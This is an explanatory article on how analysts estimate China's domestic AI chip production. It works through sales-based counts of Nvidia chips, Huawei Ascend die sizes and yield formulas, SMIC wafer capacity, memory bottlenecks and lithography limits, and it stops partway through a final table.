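# Counting AI chips that a country makes in its own factories

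## Why home-made AI chips are hard to count

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies install them in data centres by the tens of thousands, and the number a country has limits how much AI it can train and run. Researchers have fairly good estimates of how many chips American companies sell, but much weaker estimates for chips that a country designs, makes and uses itself. The main example is China, where the electronics company Huawei produces a line of accelerators called Ascend.

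Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to count than Nvidia's because they leave fewer public records. Nvidia, the American company that sells the most AI chips, orders its silicon from TSMC in Taiwan, buys memory from South Korean and American firms, and sells the finished chips to cloud companies around the world. Most of these companies publish accounts for their shareholders, and the goods cross several borders. The newest Ascend chips can go from design to data centre without leaving China, and Huawei does not regularly publish how many it makes.

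### Counting from sales records

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public dataset of AI chip sales, counts Nvidia's chips by dividing money by price. Nvidia has reported quarterly revenue from its data-centre business and, within that, from "compute", which covers chips and servers but leaves out networking equipment. Compute revenue came to $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next. Epoch takes off a few per cent for software and cloud rental, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides by an average price drawn from press reports and analysts:

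chips of one model = compute revenue × that model's share of it ÷ average price per chip

For example, the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China, brought in about $13 billion in the year to January 2025, or about 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue. Dividing that by Epoch's central price estimate of $12,200 gives about 1.1 million chips. Analysts quoted by Reuters had estimated roughly one million for calendar 2024.

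The price of the H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2023 and 2024, is less certain. Epoch uses a range of $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which cost more per chip. Any error in the price causes an error in the count. An outside check supports the method, however. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, by October of that year, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is 15% too low, but its Hopper figure is too high, so the totals differ by only about 2%. This pattern would fit a model that attributes slightly too much revenue to Hopper.

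Sales records also have weaknesses. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and within days American media reported that securities regulators were looking into its accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Even if the revenue is accurate, a sale identifies only the first buyer, and the chips may be in a different country from the one on the invoice. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that did business with Nvidia, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China, according to Digital Journal's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

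Even when a company designs chips for its own use, outsiders can sometimes estimate the number from a supplier's accounts. Google designs accelerators called TPUs, largely for its own data centres, and does not disclose how many it has. But it buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which publishes its revenue. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom had $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors, and its executives put custom accelerators at 65% to 70% of that, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other large customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, so Epoch AI assigns $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. It estimates what each TPU costs to make, adds Broadcom's margin to get a price, and divides Google's spending by that price. This method takes more steps than the one for Nvidia, and more of them are guesses, but it starts from a published figure.

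Amazon's Trainium chips show how wrong an estimate can be when the company hasn't disclosed a total. In January 2026 Epoch estimated the stock of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. It used satellite data and company statements about two large data centres, along with a rough guess at the share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times that, even though Amazon says a good deal about its data centres.

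Huawei's chips can't be counted by dividing revenue by price, because both figures are missing. The company publishes no quarterly revenue for Ascend and no running total of units. Epoch found no authoritative price even for the Ascend 950DT, the more capable version of Huawei's 2026 chip, and assumed about $20,000. Huawei also sells Ascends inside much larger systems, one of which links 384 of them across 16 racks, so a reported sale would not easily translate into a number of chips. For 2024 and 2025, Epoch blended outside analysts' figures instead of building a sales model. Those figures ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascends for 2025. The alternative is to estimate production from what goes into a chip.

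### From wafer to package

A fab, a factory that makes chips, starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, one layer at a time. After the wafer is tested, a saw cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of processed silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Its maximum size is about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 that followed it has two of about 400. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are spread more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is much more likely to contain one than a small die.

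A logic die also needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle waiting for data. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. A packaging plant places the logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and joins everything on one base. Buyers install the resulting package, so it is the sensible unit to count. Dies and packages are easy to confuse. Huang's Blackwell figure of 6 million chips, for example, counted the two dies in each package separately, so it represents 3 million packages.

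AI chips are sold months after production of their parts begins. In *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the inputs of American accelerators, Epoch AI assumes that a logic die leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. For Ascends with Chinese HBM, Epoch allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished accelerator. If a factory adds capacity in November, the extra chips therefore belong in the next year's count.

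In China a handful of companies do this work. Huawei designs the Ascend. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates logic dies for it, and CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce HBM. They do so largely because US export controls have closed off the alternatives, in three areas:

- **Finished chips.** Washington has restricted sales of the most capable accelerators to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions to fit the rules, and the government then stopped those too: the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. Policy later turned towards allowing sales of the H200, but Nvidia's outlook for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).
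- **Chipmaking equipment.** China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC makes do with an older kind and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and costlier. Its best process in mass production packs about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.
- **Memory.** Controls on HBM followed in December 2024. Chinese firms had built up a large stock of foreign HBM before the rules took effect.

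*Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, puts SMIC three to five years behind TSMC and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Export controls have made chips harder to count by pushing production from firms with informative accounts to firms that disclose much less. The shift is incomplete, as some of Huawei's Ascend chips contain logic dies from TSMC and many contain Korean memory. The total number of Ascends therefore differs from the number that Chinese factories could have made from start to finish.

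### The scarcest input sets the total

A package needs its logic dies, its memory and a place on a packaging line. Whichever of these is in shortest supply, the limiting input, fixes how many packages can come out:

finished packages = packaging yield × the smallest of

- working logic dies ÷ logic dies per package
- working memory stacks ÷ memory stacks per package
- packages that the packaging lines can start

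The number of working logic dies is wafers × dies per wafer × die yield, plus any dies the company takes from stock. A similar multiplication gives the number of memory stacks. Packaging yield is applied after both counts because a failed package usually wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chip like the 910C needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks. In one year, its maker has 1 million working logic dies, 2.4 million memory stacks and packaging lines that can start 450,000 packages. The dies are enough for 500,000 packages but the memory is enough for only 300,000, so at a packaging yield of 80%, the maker produces 240,000 accelerators. The 400,000 unused logic dies go into a die bank, a stock for later packaging. More logic wafers would have enlarged the bank without adding any accelerators. If memory became plentiful a year later, output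 could jump without any extra logic wafers. An estimate based on logic capacity alone is therefore an upper limit, and a loose one when memory is short.

The input that limits production also changes. For the big American designers it was packaging at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that four of them used 98% of TSMC's capacity for the relevant process. TSMC then expanded, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer. The same four companies took about 90% of the world HBM market in 2025, up from 66% the year before. They used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, so counting TSMC's wafers would have shown very little about AI chips. Epoch AI names HBM as Huawei's bottleneck in 2026. Huawei has partly worked around it with the Ascend 950PR, a second version of its new chip that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, so a count of HBM stacks would miss it.

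Epoch applies the same arithmetic to Nvidia, but backwards. It already has an estimate of units from sales, and it works out the wafers they must have consumed:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Here "dies per wafer" already accounts for the number of dies in each package. The number of units Huawei makes is unknown, so the estimate depends on the yields, which chipmakers guard closely. Errors in the yields multiply, so if logic dies are the limiting input, overestimating both yields by 20% makes the count 44% too high.

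### Adding unlike chips together

Counting packages gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one, so researchers convert chips into H100-equivalents before adding them up. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second and Huawei's Ascend 950DT about 1,000 trillion. The ratio is 0.51, so 100,000 Ascend 950DTs count as roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents.

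The 910C does not support the 8-bit format used for that comparison, so Epoch AI converts it by its 16-bit speed instead. That speed is usually quoted as 800 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, so the 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100. This is more than the newer Ascend counts for, since the newer chip contains much less silicon. A forecast that Huawei will double its output of packages can therefore be right even if its output of computing power rises much less.

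The measure is based on specifications and leaves out memory. The 950PR and the 950DT get the same score because they share the same logic dies, although the 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from memory and the 950PR only 1.6. This gives the 950DT a large advantage in work that repeatedly reads large amounts of data, such as generating a chatbot's answer word by word. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. Counting only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch estimates Nvidia's 2026 production at nearly 200 times Huawei's in computing speed, but 71 times in memory bandwidth.

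Huawei is also behind in software, because its programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Software can make a large difference even on identical hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that one Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text with one serving program as with another. H100-equivalents are still the most convenient way to add up a mixed stock of chips, but they don't measure how much work the chips do.

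### Output, shipments and stock

"Chips made in 2025" could mean the logic dies that left the fab, the packages that passed their final test, the units shipped to customers, or the units running in data centres by December. These counts can differ widely. After the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch AI converts into 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips. Reuters reported about 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025. All of these chips count as output, but they did not count as shipments at the time. Epoch AI tries to count chips that customers have received, whether or not anyone has switched them on.

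Nvidia's accounts list unfinished and finished goods separately, so outsiders can at least estimate how much of its stock is at each stage. These categories are harder to separate for Huawei. Epoch's figure for Ascend production in 2024 draws partly on a press report of shipments, but Huawei could be holding unpackaged dies or unsold packaged chips that it has made but not shipped, without anyone outside the company knowing.

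Yearly output is also different from the accumulated stock, which is what a country can actually use:

stock at year's end = stock a year earlier + chips delivered − chips retired

Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its estimate of the stock. This matters little while deliveries grow quickly, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock. It would matter more if production levelled off. If an analyst overestimates SMIC's yield in the same way every year, those errors add up in the estimated stock.

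An international agreement to limit frontier AI, of the kind several treaty proposals describe, would have to cover all the chips a country has, including those made before it took effect, because old chips can still train new models. A government could honestly report every new chip and still hold an unknown number of old ones. Even small counting errors matter, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators. If a country has a million, a count that is 10% too low misses 100,000, enough for at least one such project. Most of Epoch's published uncertainty intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its most reliable figures are for Nvidia.

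## Estimates from factory capacity and yield

Most published estimates of Huawei's logic supply start from the number of wafers a fab begins each month and allow for the share that goes to AI chips:

good dies per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × share of wafers used for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield

Anyone who knows the size of a die can work out how many fit on a wafer. The other inputs are trade secrets, and outsiders estimate them from leaks, equipment purchases and judgement.

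### Dies per wafer and yield

A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. The second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. In that term, πd is the wafer's circumference and √(2A) is the diagonal of a square die. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die of 666 square millimetres, the first term is 106 and the second is 26, which leaves 80 dies. The true number is a little lower because the formula ignores the gaps left between dies for the saw.

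The simplest yield formula, named after the mathematician Poisson, assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

Y = e^(−AD)

Y is the share of dies that work, e is a constant of about 2.718, A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. AD is therefore the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of dies work if their area is one square centimetre, but only 45% work if it is eight.

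### A worked estimate for 2026

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has forecast how much AI computing power China will acquire in 2026, estimated Huawei's supply of logic dies from factory capacity. The estimate starts with 60,000 wafers a month on advanced processes, or 720,000 a year. In this estimate, Huawei gets 75% of these wafers, or 540,000, and uses half of its share, 270,000, for AI chips. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 21.6 million dies before any losses.

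The yield is harder to choose, because published reports put it at 35%, 40% and 65%. Their average is 47%, which gives 10.1 million good dies. Grunewald's published median is 9.4 million. Each Ascend 910C package uses two dies, so 10 million dies would be enough for 5 million 910Cs. That is several times what Huawei is likely to ship, because it runs out of memory long before it runs out of logic dies.

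A 10% error in any input changes the estimate by 10%, but some inputs could be further off than others. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. The ranges for wafer starts and yield come from published figures, but the ranges for the two shares are only illustrative.

| Input | Low value | Good dies | High value | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 45,000 | 7.6 million | 80,000 | 13.4 million |
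| Huawei's share of them | 60% | 8.1 million | 90% | 12.1 million |
| AI chips' share of Huawei's wafers | 25% | 5.0 million | 75% | 15.1 million |
| Die yield | 35% | 7.6 million | 65% | 14.0 million |

The share that Huawei gives to AI chips affects the result most, with the high value giving three times as many dies as the low one. This input also has the least evidence behind it, and Huawei can change it within months by ordering fewer phone chips. Wafer starts and yield each change the result by a factor of almost two. The model gives 2.3 million dies with every input at its low value and 34 million with every input at its high value. The errors are unlikely to all fall on the same side, but the central figure of 10 million is less certain than it appears.

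The size of the 910C's die is well known, so it adds almost no error as long as Huawei makes only that chip. In 2026 Huawei has also been making the Ascend 950, which has much smaller dies, so a count of dies is of little use unless the analyst specifies which die. If all 270,000 wafers went to the Ascend 950, at the same density of defects, they would give about 24 million good dies.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

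Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the Poisson formula gives a density of 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same line would work. The 70% is an assumption for the example, but the larger die would have a lower yield whatever starting figure was used.

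The same density shows what Huawei gained from the Ascend 950's smaller dies, with two in each package as before:

| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Packages those dies could fill | 7 | 25 |

A wafer supplies three and a half times as many packages after the change. Part of the gain comes from using 40% less silicon in each package, which reduces its computing power, but the area of working silicon per wafer still more than doubles.

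Huawei could have put the same 800 square millimetres into a single die. A wafer holds about 64 dies of that size, and at a 12% yield only eight would work, compared with 25 working pairs of the smaller die. The smaller dies have the advantage because the factory can test each one before assembly and throw away only the bad ones. If it joined them at random, both halves would work in only 12% of pairs, the same as the yield for the large die. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, also describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as China's way to reasonable yields and large volumes.

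The Poisson formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on the same die and ruin only that one. A common alternative is Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α set to 2 and the same 70% starting point, the estimated yield of the 800-square-millimetre die rises from 12% to 22%, which is still well below the yield of smaller dies.

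These figures also show that the sources conflict. If 70% of Kirin dies worked, the yield at 666 square millimetres would be about 18%, far below any of the three reported figures. Working backwards, a 40% yield on the big die implies about 83% on the phone chip. The second pair fits better with 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). In late November, a supply-chain source told the newspaper, a Chinese business paper known in English as the Economic Observer, that yields on small advanced chips were already close to ideal, while large AI dies needed more time. This was one anonymous person's description, and it included no number.

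### Dies that partly work

The conflict may also come from different definitions of yield. An AI die is mostly copies of one computing core. When one of these cores has a defect, the maker can switch it off and sell the die in a slower version of the chip. The same supply-chain source told 经济观察报 that Chinese AI chip companies generally do this because current processes cannot guarantee that every chip reaches its full specification.

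The Poisson formula shows roughly how much this can matter. At a yield of 40%, a die has 0.92 defects on average, and 37% of all dies have exactly one. If two-thirds of those single defects fall in a core that Huawei can switch off, another 24% of all dies become saleable, and the yield rises to 64%. The same factory could therefore accurately report a yield of 40% or 64%, depending on whether it counted perfect dies or saleable ones. Whether this explains the spread in published estimates is unknown, but the spread doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong.

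The saleable yield is the right one for counting packages. But if an analyst estimating a total in H100-equivalents combines it with the speed of the full-specification chip, the total will include computing power that the weaker dies don't have. A reduction in SMIC's defects can also mislead, because Huawei may sell more full-speed chips without selling many more chips overall.

### What SMIC discloses about its capacity

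Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser transistors, and the Ascend's logic dies belong to the 7-nanometre class. In its annual report for 2020, SMIC said that it had reached its target of 15,000 wafers of installed FinFET capacity, presumably per month. That figure covered more than the 7-nanometre class, because chipmakers use FinFETs, which are fin-shaped transistors, at 16 nanometres and below.

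SMIC then stopped reporting FinFET's share of its sales in the second quarter of 2020, and in early 2022 it stopped breaking down revenue by process at all, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. In July 2022, TechInsights revealed that SMIC had been shipping 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin mining for a year.

SMIC's recent filings give its total capacity but don't break it down by process. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) states all wafer quantities in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafer as 2.25 of them. None of the research projects it lists is more advanced than 28 nanometres, a process that was in volume production elsewhere more than a decade ago. The document does not disclose that SMIC makes AI chips of the 7-nanometre class.

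SMIC's total capacity is still useful as a rough check. At the end of September 2026 it was 1.117 million 8-inch equivalents a month, according to 经济观察报, or about 496,000 12-inch wafers. Grunewald's 60,000 would be 12% of that, which is plausible. *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* reported a total of 1.02 million a year earlier, so SMIC added the equivalent of about 43,000 12-inch wafers a month. An increase in advanced capacity from 45,000 to 60,000 would account for about a third of that growth. SMIC's figures are consistent with such an expansion, but also with SMIC having spent all the money on capacity for car and power-supply chips.

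### The analysts' capacity figures

The most detailed public series of capacity estimates comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that SMIC's capacity for chips made at 7 nanometres and below will be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative.

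The arithmetic does not support their claim that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies, so even a perfect yield would not give two million. The average yield of 47% would give about 750,000 a month, or 9 million a year. The smaller dies of the Ascend 950 would not make the claim correct either, because SMIC would need a 70% yield to make two million of them from 20,000 wafers.

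The article most likely means millions per year, since the rest of it fits that reading. It says that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity, and 45,000 wafers a month would give about 20 million. It also says that a single-digit percentage of capacity is enough for more than a million dies, and 5% of 45,000 wafers a month gives almost exactly a million a year. Anyone who copied the monthly figure into a model would overstate Huawei's supply about twelvefold.

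Patel and colleagues also estimated how many chips Huawei could make from its supply of dies without a memory shortage. They give two different figures for 2025. In one passage, SMIC makes enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older, single-die 910B. In another, Huawei's total rises to only 1.175 million. For 2026, they estimate more than 5 million 910Cs, or over 10 million dies, which is close to the result from Grunewald's inputs.

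This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Grunewald's figure of 60,000 wafers a month is the same one SemiAnalysis had already published for 2026. Two models that share their most important physical input will tend to agree even if that input is wrong. The two sources also differ on how Huawei uses the wafers. At a 47% yield, the dies that Patel and colleagues expected from SMIC in 2025 would take roughly 5,600 wafers a month, about 12% of their capacity figure for the end of that year. Grunewald's shares multiply to 37.5% of capacity. If the Ascend still got only 12% of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, SMIC would make 3.2 million dies of the 910C's size, enough for 1.6 million packages. That is close to the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so logic dies would no longer be plentiful.

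Other capacity figures are lower or cover something else. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to raise 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. It also gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all capacity at 22 nanometres and below in 2025, rising to 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. The SemiAnalysis figures are near the top of these ranges, even though they cover only the 7-nanometre part of that capacity. Both sources could be right if SMIC had almost no capacity at 14 or 22 nanometres, which seems unlikely.

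The plan's later target is 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, about as much as SMIC's current capacity across all its processes. At SMIC's recent rate of growth, even going from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month would take up nearly all the capacity it adds in two years. The targets may include other companies' fabs, or SMIC may convert older lines. The targets are safer to treat as ambitions than as forecasts.

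Numbers also start to look more certain as one publication cites another. Tom's Hardware wrote that Huawei "is said to be" aiming for about 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR in 2026. Epoch AI cites that report and includes the 750,000 units in its estimate of what Huawei will produce, where they make up half the total. Epoch also takes its figures for Chinese memory wafers from SemiAnalysis. Similar totals from three organisations may therefore rest on one set of leaks and one firm's model of the factories.

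### Other uses for the wafers

Phone chips take a large part of SMIC's advanced wafers. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown that found Huawei's flagship phone processor was made on N+3, SMIC's newest process in mass production. The Ascend 950 uses the same process, so SMIC cannot use the wafers it spends on Kirin processors for AI chips. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that poor yields on large dies made phone chips the better business for SMIC.

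Huawei's phone sales can be used to test the assumed split. In October 2026 the company announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That is roughly 30 million a year on average, though probably more in recent years. A wafer holds about 460 dies of the Kirin 9020's size, and at a 70% yield about 320 of them work.

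Grunewald's inputs leave Huawei with 22,500 wafers a month after it makes its AI chips. If Huawei used them all for phone processors, it would have 87 million a year, more than twice what it seems to need. Even 40 million phone chips a year would take only about 10,400 wafers a month. Some of the remaining wafers could go into server and networking chips, but Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had TSMC make many of those, using shell companies for the networking switches.

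At least one of the inputs looks wrong, and correcting it could raise or lower the estimate of AI dies. If Huawei gets 45,000 wafers a month and uses 10,000 for phones, it has up to 35,000 left for AI chips, enough for almost 16 million dies a year. If the even split is right, Huawei gets only about 21,000 wafers a month in total and makes 4.7 million AI dies a year. The test is crude, because Kirin chips differ in size and some products may contain older ones. But phone shipments are among the few figures in this calculation that Huawei has published, and analysts could make more use of them.

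Huawei also competes with other companies for the wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 companies that want a share of these lines, including Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip designers. A national total has to include their chips. If they got the remaining quarter of capacity in Grunewald's inputs and used half of it for AI dies of similar size and yield, they would add about 3.4 million dies to Huawei's 10 million.

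A change in American rules has increased the competition for wafers. Until November 2026, Chinese designers could have chips of 16 nanometres and below made abroad without a licence if the factory or packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A rule that took effect on 19 November ended this exemption, as 经济观察报 explains, and designers now need an official classification or a licence for each case. The change weakens the 2025 argument by Patel and colleagues that SMIC could switch phone capacity to AI chips because phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi used TSMC. Redesigning a chip for a different factory takes months, so most of the orders returning to China will add to demand for wafers in 2027.

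### Huawei's own fabs

All of these estimates treat SMIC as the only manufacturer. According to Patel and colleagues, that was accurate for high-volume production in September 2025, but they believed that Huawei owned and operated several new fabs that together might produce more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware makes the more modest claim that two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines once they are fully running.

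There is little sign that this has happened yet. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only foundry in the 7-nanometre class. But a foundry makes chips for other companies, so a Huawei plant that served only Huawei might not count as one. Its wafers would not appear in SMIC's accounts, and it would have no outside customers to talk to reporters. If such plants reached 60,000 wafers a month, they would double the country's advanced capacity, and a model based on SMIC alone would miss half of it. Outsiders would most likely notice the plants through their equipment purchases.

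### Eight months from wafer to chip

SMIC also takes a long time to turn wafers into chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer to a packaged Ascend. Similar processes at TSMC take around three months. SMIC's repeated exposures probably explain part of the difference.

If production takes eight months, a wafer that SMIC starts in May becomes a chip the following January. The Ascends that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, when its capacity was smaller. If SMIC averaged 45,000 wafers a month in that period instead of 60,000, the dies available for 2026 packages fall from 10.1 million to 7.6 million. While SMIC is expanding, multiplying the current year's monthly capacity by twelve overstates the number of chips finished that year.

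The delay also means that SMIC has more unfinished wafers in its factories at any moment. If it starts 22,500 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips and each takes eight months, 180,000 are in progress, compared with 67,500 at TSMC's pace. Those 180,000 wafers would yield about 6.7 million good dies. A count of finished chips would include none of these dies, but Huawei could keep receiving them for months even if SMIC stopped starting new wafers.

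### Tight supply in late 2026

The newest reports describe a shortage of wafers. SMIC's utilisation, the share of its capacity in use, rose from 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to James, to 97.3% in the third. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the company had slowed work on engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders. Fabs normally keep about 5% of capacity for that work, an industry source told 经济观察报. The utilisation figures don't prove that the 7-nanometre lines are full, because they cover all of SMIC's processes and Zhao attributed much of the demand to supporting chips, such as those for power management.

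Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted in the same article, says Chinese fabs have already assigned almost all of their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and expects no real increase before the second half. Zhao expects supply for AI-related chips to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

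The reported target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs is hard to reconcile with the larger capacity estimates. Meeting it would take 1.5 million logic dies. At the 35% yield from the Kirin example, SMIC could make them with about 2,500 wafers a month. At the defect density implied by a 40% yield on the 910C's die, it would need about 1,500. Both figures are a small fraction of the 22,500 wafers a month that Grunewald's inputs assign to Huawei's AI chips.

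Huawei may be short of HBM rather than logic dies. Lin ranks HBM ahead of advanced logic as the main bottleneck, and Huawei could be putting unused dies into a die bank while smaller designers go without wafers. Alternatively, SMIC may make far fewer good dies than modelled because analysts have overestimated its capacity or yield. A large die bank would favour the first explanation over the second, but Huawei has not published how many dies it holds.

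## Estimates from chipmaking equipment and factory construction

Foreign companies built most of the machines in SMIC's advanced fabs, so outsiders can check estimates of its capacity against the equipment it could have bought. The largest suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. All five publish accounts, and their machines go through customs on the way into China, while the Ascend chips made on those machines may never leave China.

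Equipment records give a ceiling on output, because a fab can't process more wafers than its machines can handle. But it can process far fewer, and it can use the same machines for phone or car chips. The most informative ceiling comes from the machine that is hardest to replace. In China that is the lithography machine, because Chinese companies already make many of the other tools.

### From scanners to wafers

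SMIC prints its advanced chips with immersion scanners. These are lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows finer patterns. ASML makes almost all of them. The capacity of a fleet is:

finished wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime ÷ exposures per finished wafer

Uptime here means the share of hours a scanner spends on wafers for sale. "Wafers per hour" counts single exposures, but each wafer goes back to the scanner dozens of times as the fab builds up its layers. Doubling the number of exposures per wafer therefore halves output, just as removing half the machines would.

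A 7-nanometre process needs many exposures because of a limit in optics:

smallest printable line = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

λ is the wavelength of the light, 193 nanometres for these scanners. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects, and is 1.35 on the best immersion machines. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The smallest line is therefore about 36 nanometres wide, and with a gap of the same width the pattern repeats every 72 nanometres. The tightest patterns in a 7-nanometre process repeat roughly every 30 to 40.

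Chipmakers get around the limit by multiplying the lines after printing them. They coat both sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating the process gives four. The fab then needs further exposures to cut the lines into shape, and these take up scanner time. According to SemiAnalysis, both TSMC and SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way.

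Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which SMIC's process uses roughly 19 masks (stencils for one exposure each) for this kind of patterning, from the transistors up to the second layer of metal wiring. A similar process that uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) needs about 10.

ASML's current flagship immersion scanners can expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. One running for 80% of the 730 hours in a month would make about 193,000 exposures. That is enough for 19,300 finished wafers at 10 exposures each, or 10,100 if repeated patterning raises the number of exposures to 19.

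A real scanner at SMIC probably supports far fewer than 10,100 wafers. Many of China's machines are older and slower than the flagship, and the count of 19 masks leaves out the upper layers of wiring and everything that needs only one exposure. The table adds a slower speed and a higher number of exposures, both chosen for illustration. The 80% uptime is also an assumption. The last column gives the number of scanners needed for 60,000 wafers a month, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026.

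| Wafers per hour | Exposures per finished wafer | Finished wafers per scanner per month | Scanners for 60,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 19 | 10,100 | 6 |
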